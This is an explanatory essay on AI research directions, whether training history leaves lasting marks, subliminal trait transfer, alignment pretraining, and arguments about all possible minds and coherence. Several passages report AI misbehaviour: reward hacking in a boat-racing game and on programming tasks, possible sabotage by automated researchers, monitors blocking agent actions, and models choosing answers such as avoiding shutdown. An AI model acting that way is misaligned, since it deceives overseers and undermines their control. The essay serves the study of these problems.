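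Experiments on whether next-token prediction produces a model of the world have had mixed results. Researchers trained a small GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board. Others trained transformers on driving directions in New York until their predictions were almost perfect, but the map the transformers had learned contained many impossible routes. A model can evidently predict well with either an accurate or an inaccurate picture of the world, so its test scores don't show which one it has.

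A result from late 2026 counts against LeCun. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6%. Hindustan Times reports that its skill extended to tasks it had never explicitly practised. A simulated robot is easier to control than a real one, and the score doesn't show that Fable learned efficiently. But it is a large improvement in physical action, where critics expected language models to be weakest.

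Another complaint is that current models need too much experience and stop learning once they are released. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so this looks like a weakness of today's machine learning in general. World models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves, may share this weakness. In mid-2026 the head of Odyssey, which builds world models, compared the general-purpose ones to GPT-2. They will need far more data to improve as GPT models did, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is scarcer than text.

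David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to produce superintelligence from systems that learn only from experience, without human data. AlphaZero showed that this can work when it beat the chess program Stockfish without studying any human games. But chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner. Nobody has an equally clear score for running a hospital, so a system trained to run one would have much more room for reward hacking.

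Others doubt that language models can invent new concepts. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however tightly people weave it, and he wants to combine language models with structured, symbolic reasoning. His company's software suggested a layered lattice, like a butterfly's wing, for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. But Claude Opus 4.8 designed something similar when the Transformer writer and her editor gave it the same problem. Scientists had already been publishing on such lattices for decades.

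Genewein and colleagues discuss a more careful version of this doubt, the "abstraction barrier". They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model would arrive at general relativity, because it wouldn't have the concepts. Models have since produced a good deal of new mathematics, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which is evidence against the idea that they only repeat what people have written. But a proof can be new and still use familiar concepts, so these results don't settle whether the barrier exists.

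The technical criticisms of current methods are stronger than the demonstrations of alternatives. By mid-2026 the alternatives had produced robots that handled unfamiliar objects, short-lived simulated worlds and, years earlier, wins at board games, while language models were doing much of the work at AI companies. The strongest sign that something is missing comes from inside the leading companies. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gives roughly even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. If such a company makes the discovery, it will probably apply its existing data, tests and staff to the new system, so much more would carry over from current systems than if the discovery came from a start-up that had avoided human text on principle.

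### If AI invents the next paradigm

Language models might also make the discovery themselves. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, points out that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". He doubts this will happen soon, since he expects language models to have trouble thinking outside their own paradigm.

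An Anthropic test reported by gentic.news gives some evidence of AI systems' judgement as researchers. It compared the next steps that models and humans chose in research sessions, and the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is much easier than seeing that the whole project rests on the wrong idea, and Anthropic still considers that kind of judgement a human advantage. But AI could find a new paradigm with mediocre judgement if it tried enough ideas. Genewein and colleagues note that a company can multiply its AI researchers by 20 within hours by moving chips from other work, while training people takes years. The AI researchers would then compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

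Automated researchers might also spend their time improving language models, which is the easier way to raise next quarter's scores. Genewein and colleagues expect people to look harder for a new paradigm only if scaling reaches a limit. So automated research could delay a new paradigm as well as bring one about.

Suppose a group of language models designs a superintelligent learner that shares neither their architecture nor their learning algorithm. Any trait that depends on those, such as readable reasoning, would probably disappear, and the tools researchers had built to interpret transformers might be useless.

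The language models would still give their successor a goal, as a reward or a written description of good behaviour. But a system doesn't necessarily adopt the goal its designers intended. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A language model with decent values could write a careless reward and produce a successor that shares none of those values.

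The new learner could inherit more from current systems through training data. If it read human text, or text by language models, it might pick up some of the ordinary human values that Marblestone thinks current models absorb from their data. He thinks developers may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising such models before systems that start from nothing. If the new learner trained in simulations instead, its designers would still choose what the simulated worlds contained and which achievements counted, but their values would influence it much less directly.

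Evaluation methods would probably survive best, at least at first, because developers need to compare the new system with the old one. Their flaws would survive too. If language models write the tests and grade the answers, an error they all share could affect the new system's training and also keep the tests from detecting that effect. Developers would have to drop tests that rely on reading a model's reasoning, but they could keep tests of what a system does.

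In this case, researchers experimenting on current systems would learn more about the designers of superintelligence than about superintelligence itself. It would matter a lot whether language models cut corners in research, sabotage work they dislike or report failures honestly, because people can check only a little of the models' work. Mint reports that around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

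### What would change the odds

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall the least likely future because its curves haven't flattened. This is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one until it bends. A full year without a new record on Epoch's index, while computing power kept growing, would be clearer evidence of a stall. Given how often records have fallen since 2024, it would seriously weaken the view that current methods lead all the way to superintelligence. The case for continuity would be much stronger than it is now if the index kept rising at a similar rate after most training had moved away from human text, because the methods would have kept working without relying mainly on the data they began with.

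The strongest evidence for a replacement for current methods would be a system that learned without human text and became good at many unrelated things from a modest amount of experience. Matching a much larger language model on tasks that neither had practised would be enough to attract money quickly, even if the system didn't beat the best language model. Narrow victories would be weaker evidence, since AlphaZero had already won several in 2017. But if Byrnes is right about how fast a new paradigm would develop, people might see this evidence only months before superintelligence, or not at all.

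The abstraction barrier is easier to test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before some discovery, give it the relevant observations, and see whether it finds the missing concept. Success would remove one of the better reasons for expecting a break from current methods, but failure would be hard to interpret because there is so little old text to train on.

Outsiders would need to know where new ideas come from to judge whether AI is inventing the next paradigm. They couldn't tell from a rise in Anthropic's AL4 share from 26% to 60%, since people could still be choosing every direction. They would learn more if a company reported that AI had proposed a new learning algorithm, argued for it against the staff's expectations and turned out to be right at full scale. Companies could publish the origin of each major change to their training, perhaps after a delay to protect trade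 secrets. Without such records, even a company's own staff may find it hard to say afterwards whether the crucial idea came from a person or from AI.

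## Whether training history leaves lasting marks

A later AI system can inherit an earlier one's character only if training preserves it. The path-dependence argument therefore depends on whether a network reaches the same solution when its training history changes. Researchers can test this by training the same network twice, but the second time shuffling the data, starting from different random numbers or adding an extra stage early on.

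*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, describes what to expect if training history affects the final model and what to expect if it doesn't. An inductive bias is a training procedure's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If training history doesn't matter, people can work out this tendency by comparing finished solutions, for example by asking which is simpler. Otherwise, they have to follow training step by step.

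### Two pictures of training

With high path dependence, what a network learns early affects what it can learn later. If the network finds a clumsy circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) that works well enough, little error remains to push training towards a better one. Two runs that happen to find different circuits can then stay different permanently. With low path dependence, better circuits eventually replace the clumsy ones, and all runs produce roughly the same network.

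High path dependence would help anyone who wants to test a model before it becomes too capable to test safely, because a half-trained model would resemble the finished one. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams, a network seems to have settled on one of two components, but a new component appears late in training and destroys both. Engineers who had found a safe component halfway through would have been falsely reassured. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that general-purpose reasoning might also appear late and wipe out much of what the network had learned. But high path dependence also means that two companies that followed nearly the same recipe could get models with quite different motives, so one company's safety results would be less informative about the other's model.

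Hebbar and Hubinger expect the various kinds of path dependence to occur together, but say they have no proof. One commenter argued for distinguishing at least two of them, because almost every random starting point might lead to the same result while a small deliberate change leads to a different one. If chance alone would produce the different result once in 10¹⁵ runs, engineers need to supply only about 50 bits of selection to get it, since log₂ 10¹⁵ ≈ 50. The commenter thinks a hundred training steps with an added penalty could provide that much. So even if runs with different random seeds reach the same result, developers' choices may still matter.

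Another comment concerns models that influence their own training data, which the commenter expected to be the source of most safety-relevant path dependence. Pretraining text is the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so its early behaviour affects what it learns from next. Suppose one copy of a model happens to try a reward hack on a programming task, and it works. Training then makes that copy more likely to try the hack again, much like the feedback in the Pólya urn. Another copy that never tries it gets no such reward, and may become good at programming before it discovers the trick. The commenter also thought that chains of thought could bring some of this path dependence to language models. Since 2022, developers have made both reinforcement learning and written reasoning a much larger part of training, so experiments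 on pretraining alone may understate how much history matters.

### Runs that score alike and behave differently

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports a well-known early experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran training 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained model and teaching it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small final layer that gives the answer.

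On new sentences of the familiar kind, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. A second test used sentences for which a simple shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. It implies that "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", which is wrong. On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Some runs had learned to use grammar to some extent and others hadn't, and nobody could have told which from their scores on the familiar kind of sentence.

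*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and others about the same 100 models. The models that used grammar and the models that used the shortcut rule were in separate basins, which roughly means that gradually changing a model from one group into a model from the other would make it worse along the way. More training of the same kind would therefore be unlikely to bring the two groups together.

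A larger model can vary more between training runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a language task. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs, after allowing for the chance effects of using a finite test set, was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Two models are too few to show a trend, and other evidence suggests that larger models are more alike in some ways.

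*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5. The researchers trained eight copies to prefer owls, using the same recipe but different random seeds, which also determined which 90 examples each copy saw. All eight then mentioned owls in every test answer about animals, so this test showed no difference between them. But when the researchers asked them to continue a list of numbers and reply with numbers only, six copies complied at least 61% of the time and the other two less than 3%. This gap looks like the distinct clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger describe, although eight copies are too few to establish that.

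Each set of runs in these experiments started from a single pretrained model, so the differences between runs arose in a short final stage. The experiments show that small accidents late in training can matter, but not whether the effects of accidents early in pretraining would last through the rest of training.

### Evidence that the route matters little

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared ordinary training with a procedure that has no history at all. Imagine choosing all of a network's parameters at random, keeping the network only if it fits the training data S perfectly, and otherwise starting again. The chance of ending up with a particular rule f that fits the data is

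P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random parameters produce f, and P(S) is the chance that they produce any rule that fits. If random parameters produce one such rule ten times as often as another, this procedure also finds it ten times as often.

Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters and adjusts them slightly after each small batch of examples. To see which rules SGD finds, Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million small networks for each experiment. They couldn't sample random networks until they found ones that fit the data, because almost none do, so they estimated the results with a mathematical approximation for very wide networks. SGD and random sampling mostly found the same rules with similar probabilities. The probabilities of rules that fit the data could differ by hundreds of orders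 of magnitude, and the most likely rules were simple and worked well on new examples. Changing the training algorithm or the batch size had a small but measurable effect.

This supports the picture of low path dependence, because it suggests the outcome depends mainly on how common each solution is among all possible parameter settings. But the networks were tiny by current standards and only sorted inputs into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Mingard and colleagues also counted two networks as having learned the same rule if they gave the same answers on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data. The 100 BERT runs also mostly agreed on examples of that kind.

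The two results are therefore compatible. Suppose half of the parameter settings that fit BERT's training data use grammar and half use the lazy rule. Even a procedure with no history would then produce each kind of model half the time, so runs would differ by chance, without early events having any special influence. Whether early events have that influence makes little difference for predicting how the next model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

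In a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a reader gave more evidence for convergence. Language models of many sizes and several architectures suddenly form "induction heads", circuits that help them continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they do so at about the same point in training. The reader added that the timing is very sensitive to how the model encodes word positions. Similar models may therefore learn the same useful thing at slightly different times, at least when it helps them predict nearly all text.

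### Do capable models come to represent the world alike?

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which its later layers use. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that these representations converge as models improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as predicting convergence across different architectures, tasks and kinds of data, towards an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure. If this is right, a vision model trained on photographs and a language model trained on text will come to organise things in similar ways, because photographs and text depend on the same world.

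To test this, researchers need to compare lists of numbers that may have different lengths and no common coordinates. Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours. Suppose researchers give 1,001 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with the language model, then calculate what share of the ten appears in both sets. The score is the average share across all the items. With k neighbours and n items, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 10/1,000, or 1%.

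Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that scores on these measures can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. The score that unrelated models get by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of items and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each item. Larger models use longer lists, so they look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a good match by luck, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

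Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that the photographs no longer matched their captions, and rerunning the comparison. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data typically produced. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the similarity in nearest neighbours remained. Models increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

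Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may remove too much. They show that adjusting for the choice of the best-matching layers can itself flatten the trend in overall similarity, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still show convergence after the correction differ from those that don't in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover small neighbourhoods or the whole space, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. By late 2026, the neighbourhood result had held up in the main retest, but people were still arguing about global convergence.

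A philosophical objection comes from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which accepts that models might converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, but denies that this alone shows they have found a single underlying reality, since they could also share spurious correlations. This matters for superintelligence because today's models learn from overlapping collections of human text and images, so their agreement might come from the world or from what people choose to write about and photograph. An AI that learned in simulated worlds would encounter much of the same physics without most of these human habits.

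Even if two models represented the relations between things in exactly the same way, their motives could differ. Two chemists can have the same understanding of which compounds are poisonous, although one treats patients and the other wants to murder someone. Convergence of representations may help researchers find a concept such as deception inside a future model, since the concepts represented near it may be familiar, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will deceive anyone.

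### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, can pass on a preference even when those outputs seem unrelated to it. They named the effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure. They told a teacher model that it loved some animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded replies that contained anything else. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. When the teacher had been told it loved wolves, the share of the student's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best of the standard settings.

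Cloud and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for the case in which the teacher and student start from the same parameters θ. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that learning the preference moves the teacher a small distance v away from θ. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about Jv, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, it moves by ηJᵀJv, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

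v · (ηJᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whether the input is a list of numbers or anything else. So imitating the teacher on numbers generally also moves the student towards the teacher's preference. If the student starts from different parameters, its output responds differently to changes in them, and this guarantee no longer holds.

In most experiments, the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model, but it can occur when they don't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. One explanation, described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) and developed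 in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activity, and the student learns to add something similar. That addition would probably have less effect on a model that arranges its internal activity differently.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the things that two copies of "the same model" share. They used small models, mostly from the Pythia and OLMo families, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference was stronger than every control's, and those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

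| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not data order (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting parameters (Pythia) | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Everything (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 |
| Neither starting parameters nor body of text (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 |
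| Similar tokens only: one Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The second row is direct evidence that training history leaves a mark. Those models started with identical parameters and read the same text in different orders, yet the median rise between them was only about a sixth of the rise between copies of one finished model. Whatever the two networks had learned in common, they seem to have stored it differently.

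Tang and colleagues also found that some publicly released Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting parameters actually had the same ones, so the team trained new models. Researchers who used the original models to show that starting parameters make little difference should check their results.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also largely vanished when they changed the standing instruction that tells the model what it is. The wolf-loving student named wolves 50.4% of the time with that instruction but only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all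 the parameters, though only in a model with 160 million parameters.

The effect may matter more in practice in a newer kind of distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and that sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher gave words for bears a higher probability throughout the text and the student could copy that directly. In one pairing of different models, almost none of the preference passed once the researchers removed animal names from the comparison.

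All this concerns a single step from teacher to student. Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations, training each on numbers from the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, while the first generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Between those two generations, the trait kept an average of about 90% of its strength at each step. The losses shrank from about 14% a step in the early generations to about 7% in the later ones, so a calculation that assumes a constant loss would overestimate how fast the trait fades.

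When the researchers removed the standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding this difference to the activity of an untouched model made that model mention owls in about 19% of its answers. A test of behaviour in one setting can therefore miss an inherited trait.

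But unlike real successors, each generation was a fresh copy of the same original model. The researchers had also picked two of the three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable numbers. A love of owls is a very simple trait, and the experiments don't show that something as complicated as a willingness to seek power would last as long, particularly if developers trained against it.

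### What models learn from reading about AI

Models can also inherit traits in a much more ordinary way, through text. Developers train models on what people write about AI, including stories about machines that deceive their makers, and then train them to play an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how the models behave.

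Researchers pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others were trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dangerous temptation. The AI systems gave in to it in one model's documents and resisted it in the other's. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable answer and one misaligned answer, such as avoiding shutdown.

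| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, familiar scenarios | Misaligned answers, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The new scenarios are the better test because the extra documents didn't cover them. Good examples still helped a great deal in those scenarios, but bad examples made no difference. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many stories about bad AI that adding more has little effect.

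All four models then went through the same further training, which taught them to hold conversations and to favor some answers over others. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This 25-point gap was about two thirds of the 36-point gap before the further training. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may more easily target a fault that the model has learned clearly. In some other setups, documents about misaligned AI did cause a lasting increase in misalignment.

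The timing of the documents mattered little. A model that saw documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of its initial training gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw such documents throughout, even though the first model saw about a tenth as many. This counts against the idea that what a model learns first has an especially strong influence on it. The text had a lasting effect without having to appear early in training. Developers, as well as people who want to make a model worse, may therefore be able to change what it has picked up fairly late in training.

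Tice and colleagues trained each kind of model only once, since one run took about 20,000 hours of chip time. They tested what the models said they would choose, not how they acted. Their further training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks, so a company that trains its models on millions of programming tasks might overwrite much more than a third of the effect. They also found that training on text about good AI didn't protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrow examples of bad conduct.

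### Which properties converge

Models from different training runs behave most alike on familiar kinds of input. Different runs of BERT got nearly the same scores, and small networks tend to find the same simple rules however developers train them. Models' representations of the world probably converge to some extent too, at least in which things they treat as similar. There are also theorems about what every capable agent must learn. But the agreement is coarse. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that two networks can train on the same text and still store what they learn in ways that don't match.

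Behaviour varies more between training runs in unfamiliar situations, though not in all of them. BERT's runs differed greatly on one of the six main groups of difficult sentences and were reasonably consistent on the other five. They diverged where two rules fit the training data almost equally well but gave different answers on the test. Researchers who want to know whether a finding will carry over should therefore look for other rules that would have scored the same in training.

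It is less clear that dispositions vary between training runs. Student models that acquired a preference for owls and models trained on text about good AI show that dispositions respond strongly to data. But researchers changed that data on purpose, so the results don't show how much two models would differ by accident. Nobody in these studies trained several large models from scratch with different seeds, put them all through the same reinforcement learning and compared their tendency to deceive. That experiment would best test the claim that capable models converge on the same knowledge but differ in their goals. It would be expensive, however, and companies have little commercial reason to train the same model twice.

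Developers can reduce the variation by training on more kinds of situations. If BERT's training data had contained thousands of swapped sentences, the lazy rule would have scored badly, and training would probably have removed it in most runs. The same approach should make future models more consistent across a wide range of work. But training can't include a real opportunity to take over, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give.

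## The case against universal claims about all possible minds

Experiments on training history compare networks that people have built, whereas agent foundations aims to cover almost any sufficiently capable agent. Yet a well-known argument against generalising about minds comes from MIRI's own co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he tells readers to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space", which is the set of all possible minds, considered as designs or programs.

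Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 ways to fill in a trillion bits, a number with about 300 billion digits. So a claim about every such mind has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one such mind has some property has that many chances to be true. He concludes that for almost any logically consistent property, some mind in this space has it.

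Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is a trick question to ask what AIs will be like and what they will do. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers nearly everything else that could think. On a map of possible minds, he puts all humans in a tiny dot, and two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person differs from a petunia. People who feel sure what any mind would do have usually imagined what they would do in its place. They make the opposite mistake when they conclude that no mind would do something because they can think of reasons not to.

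A later version, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, assumes a billion yes-or-no design choices, which gives 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. Arbital, a reference site, files it under the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. It argues against the belief that clever AIs will automatically be benevolent, or automatically hostile. This version is also more cautious, calling universal claims "much more dubious" than claims about at least one AI and allowing claims about most minds. It adds that if most minds would have some property that people dislike, engineers may be able to find an unusual design that lacks it.

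### Why the number of designs settles so little

The argument would be overwhelming if each design were a separate test of the claim. Suppose every design had an independent chance ε of violating it. The chance that all N designs comply would be

(1 − ε)^N

If each possible mind design had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being a counterexample, a universal claim about all 40-bit designs would have about a one-in-three chance of being true. At 50 bits, the chance would already be negligible, and Yudkowsky allows designs of up to a trillion bits.

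But designs aren't independent. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, proves that there are infinitely many minds, and his proof illustrates the problem. He takes a mind with a favourite number N, makes a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and repeats this forever. In another version, he adds a delay of one nanosecond after each step of the mind's computation, then two, and so on. Each change produces a new mind by his definition. Yet if the original mind would lie to its makers, nearly all the copies with different favourite numbers presumably would too, so an infinite family of minds can provide barely more than one test of a claim about lying.

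The same thing can happen within the trillion bits. Suppose a mind's working code takes up a billion bits and the rest is data that it never reads. Then 2^999,000,000,000 versions of this mind behave identically. Most of the number in the argument could come from differences that nobody cares about.

We can't infer which designs people will build from the number that are possible. Developers don't pick programs at random, and their training methods find some solutions far more often than others. A superintelligence that wants only to count blades of grass may be possible, but so is every book that could be written in a given alphabet, and knowing that doesn't help us predict next year's novels. The existence of a safe design is also little reassurance, since developers still have to find it.

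Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. It implies that no single procedure can take any program and correctly decide whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This limits the testing of arbitrary programs, but it does not rule out all universal claims, because people can still prove things about a particular program, or about infinitely many programs that have something in common.

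### A limit that every sorting program obeys

Sorting gives an example of a universal claim that does hold. Suppose a program has to put five different items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. There are infinitely many such programs, and every one needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case.

The five items could start in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 sets of answers. At least two of the 120 starting orders must therefore give the same answers. The program rearranges the items in the same way for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Seven comparisons allow 128 sets of answers, and there is a program that needs only seven.

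No program is guaranteed to sort five items with six comparisons, whether a person, evolution or a superintelligence wrote it. The limit comes from the task, so we can establish it without examining programs one by one. Yudkowsky's conclusion allows for such limits because it covers only logically consistent properties, and such a guarantee isn't one. But we have to do the mathematics to find out which properties are inconsistent, because counting designs doesn't show this.

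The limit also applies only to programs that work by comparing items. A program that can read numbers written on the items can put each one straight into a numbered slot without comparing any of them. The limit is therefore a conditional universal claim, meaning one about every system that meets a stated condition. Anyone who applies such a claim to superintelligence has to show that a superintelligence would meet the condition.

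If a property is part of the definition of a mind, then saying that all minds have it is true but uninformative. Yudkowsky complains about people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is by definition not a mind. Yampolskiy defines a mind as an intelligence with a knowledge base about its environment, so every mind knows something about its environment by definition. A more useful condition would describe what a system can do, so that people could check it without first settling what a mind is.

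The generalisations of agent foundations also need to be limited to certain kinds of agent. Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents have, by default, a reason to preserve their preferences. This is false as a claim about all possible minds, because there is surely some possible program that is brilliant but doesn't care what its successor wants. But it is very plausible for any agent that chooses its successor by predicting the consequences and judging them by its present goals. The best-known argument that a superintelligence would be such an agent is based on coherence.

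### Money pumps and coherence

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. An agent might prefer coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa, and be willing to pay a cent for any swap it likes. If it starts with a cup of tea, a trader can swap the tea for coffee, the coffee for cocoa and the cocoa for tea, collecting a cent each time. The agent then has its tea back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

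The argument from money pumps is that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone do this to it, so its preferences would have to be consistent. Its defenders usually connect this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. The theorem has four conditions. The agent must have a view on any two gambles, either preferring one or being indifferent (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both options must not reverse its preference (independence). And no outcome can be so good or bad that tiny chances of it outweigh everything else (continuity). An agent meets these conditions exactly when there is some function u, called a utility function, such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility

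p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each x is a possible outcome and each p is its probability.

From here it seems a short step to a dangerous AI that pursues one goal at everyone else's expense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the step is invalid. Take any policy at all, meaning a rule that gives the agent's action a after each possible history h. Now define

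U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives it the maximum score of 1 at every step. So every policy maximises some utility function, including the policy of a robot that just twitches or an agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it doesn't want anything.

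The construction depends on assigning utility to whole histories of actions and observations. If utility could depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, such as who owns what, the agent that pays to go round in circles would be incoherent. But Shah points out that the theorem does not require a superintelligence to care only about such states.

Shah argues that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence will have goals. An agent could understand very well how the world works and simply not act on that understanding, which is his reply to the objection that a twitching robot is not superintelligent. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but he argues that anyone who expects a superintelligence to have goals has to rely on facts like this about what people build.

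Some of those facts are fairly strong. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, and an AI that uses its resources going round in circles gets worse results than one that doesn't, so training would tend to remove that tendency. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah along broadly similar lines, treating coherence as a pressure that makes some behaviour more likely but not inevitable. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, but that there is still some pressure towards it.

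This position is reasonable, but it replaces a theorem about all agents with a forecast about the ones that training and commerce produce. People have to find out empirically how strong the pressure is and what it pushes against. Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' choices are.

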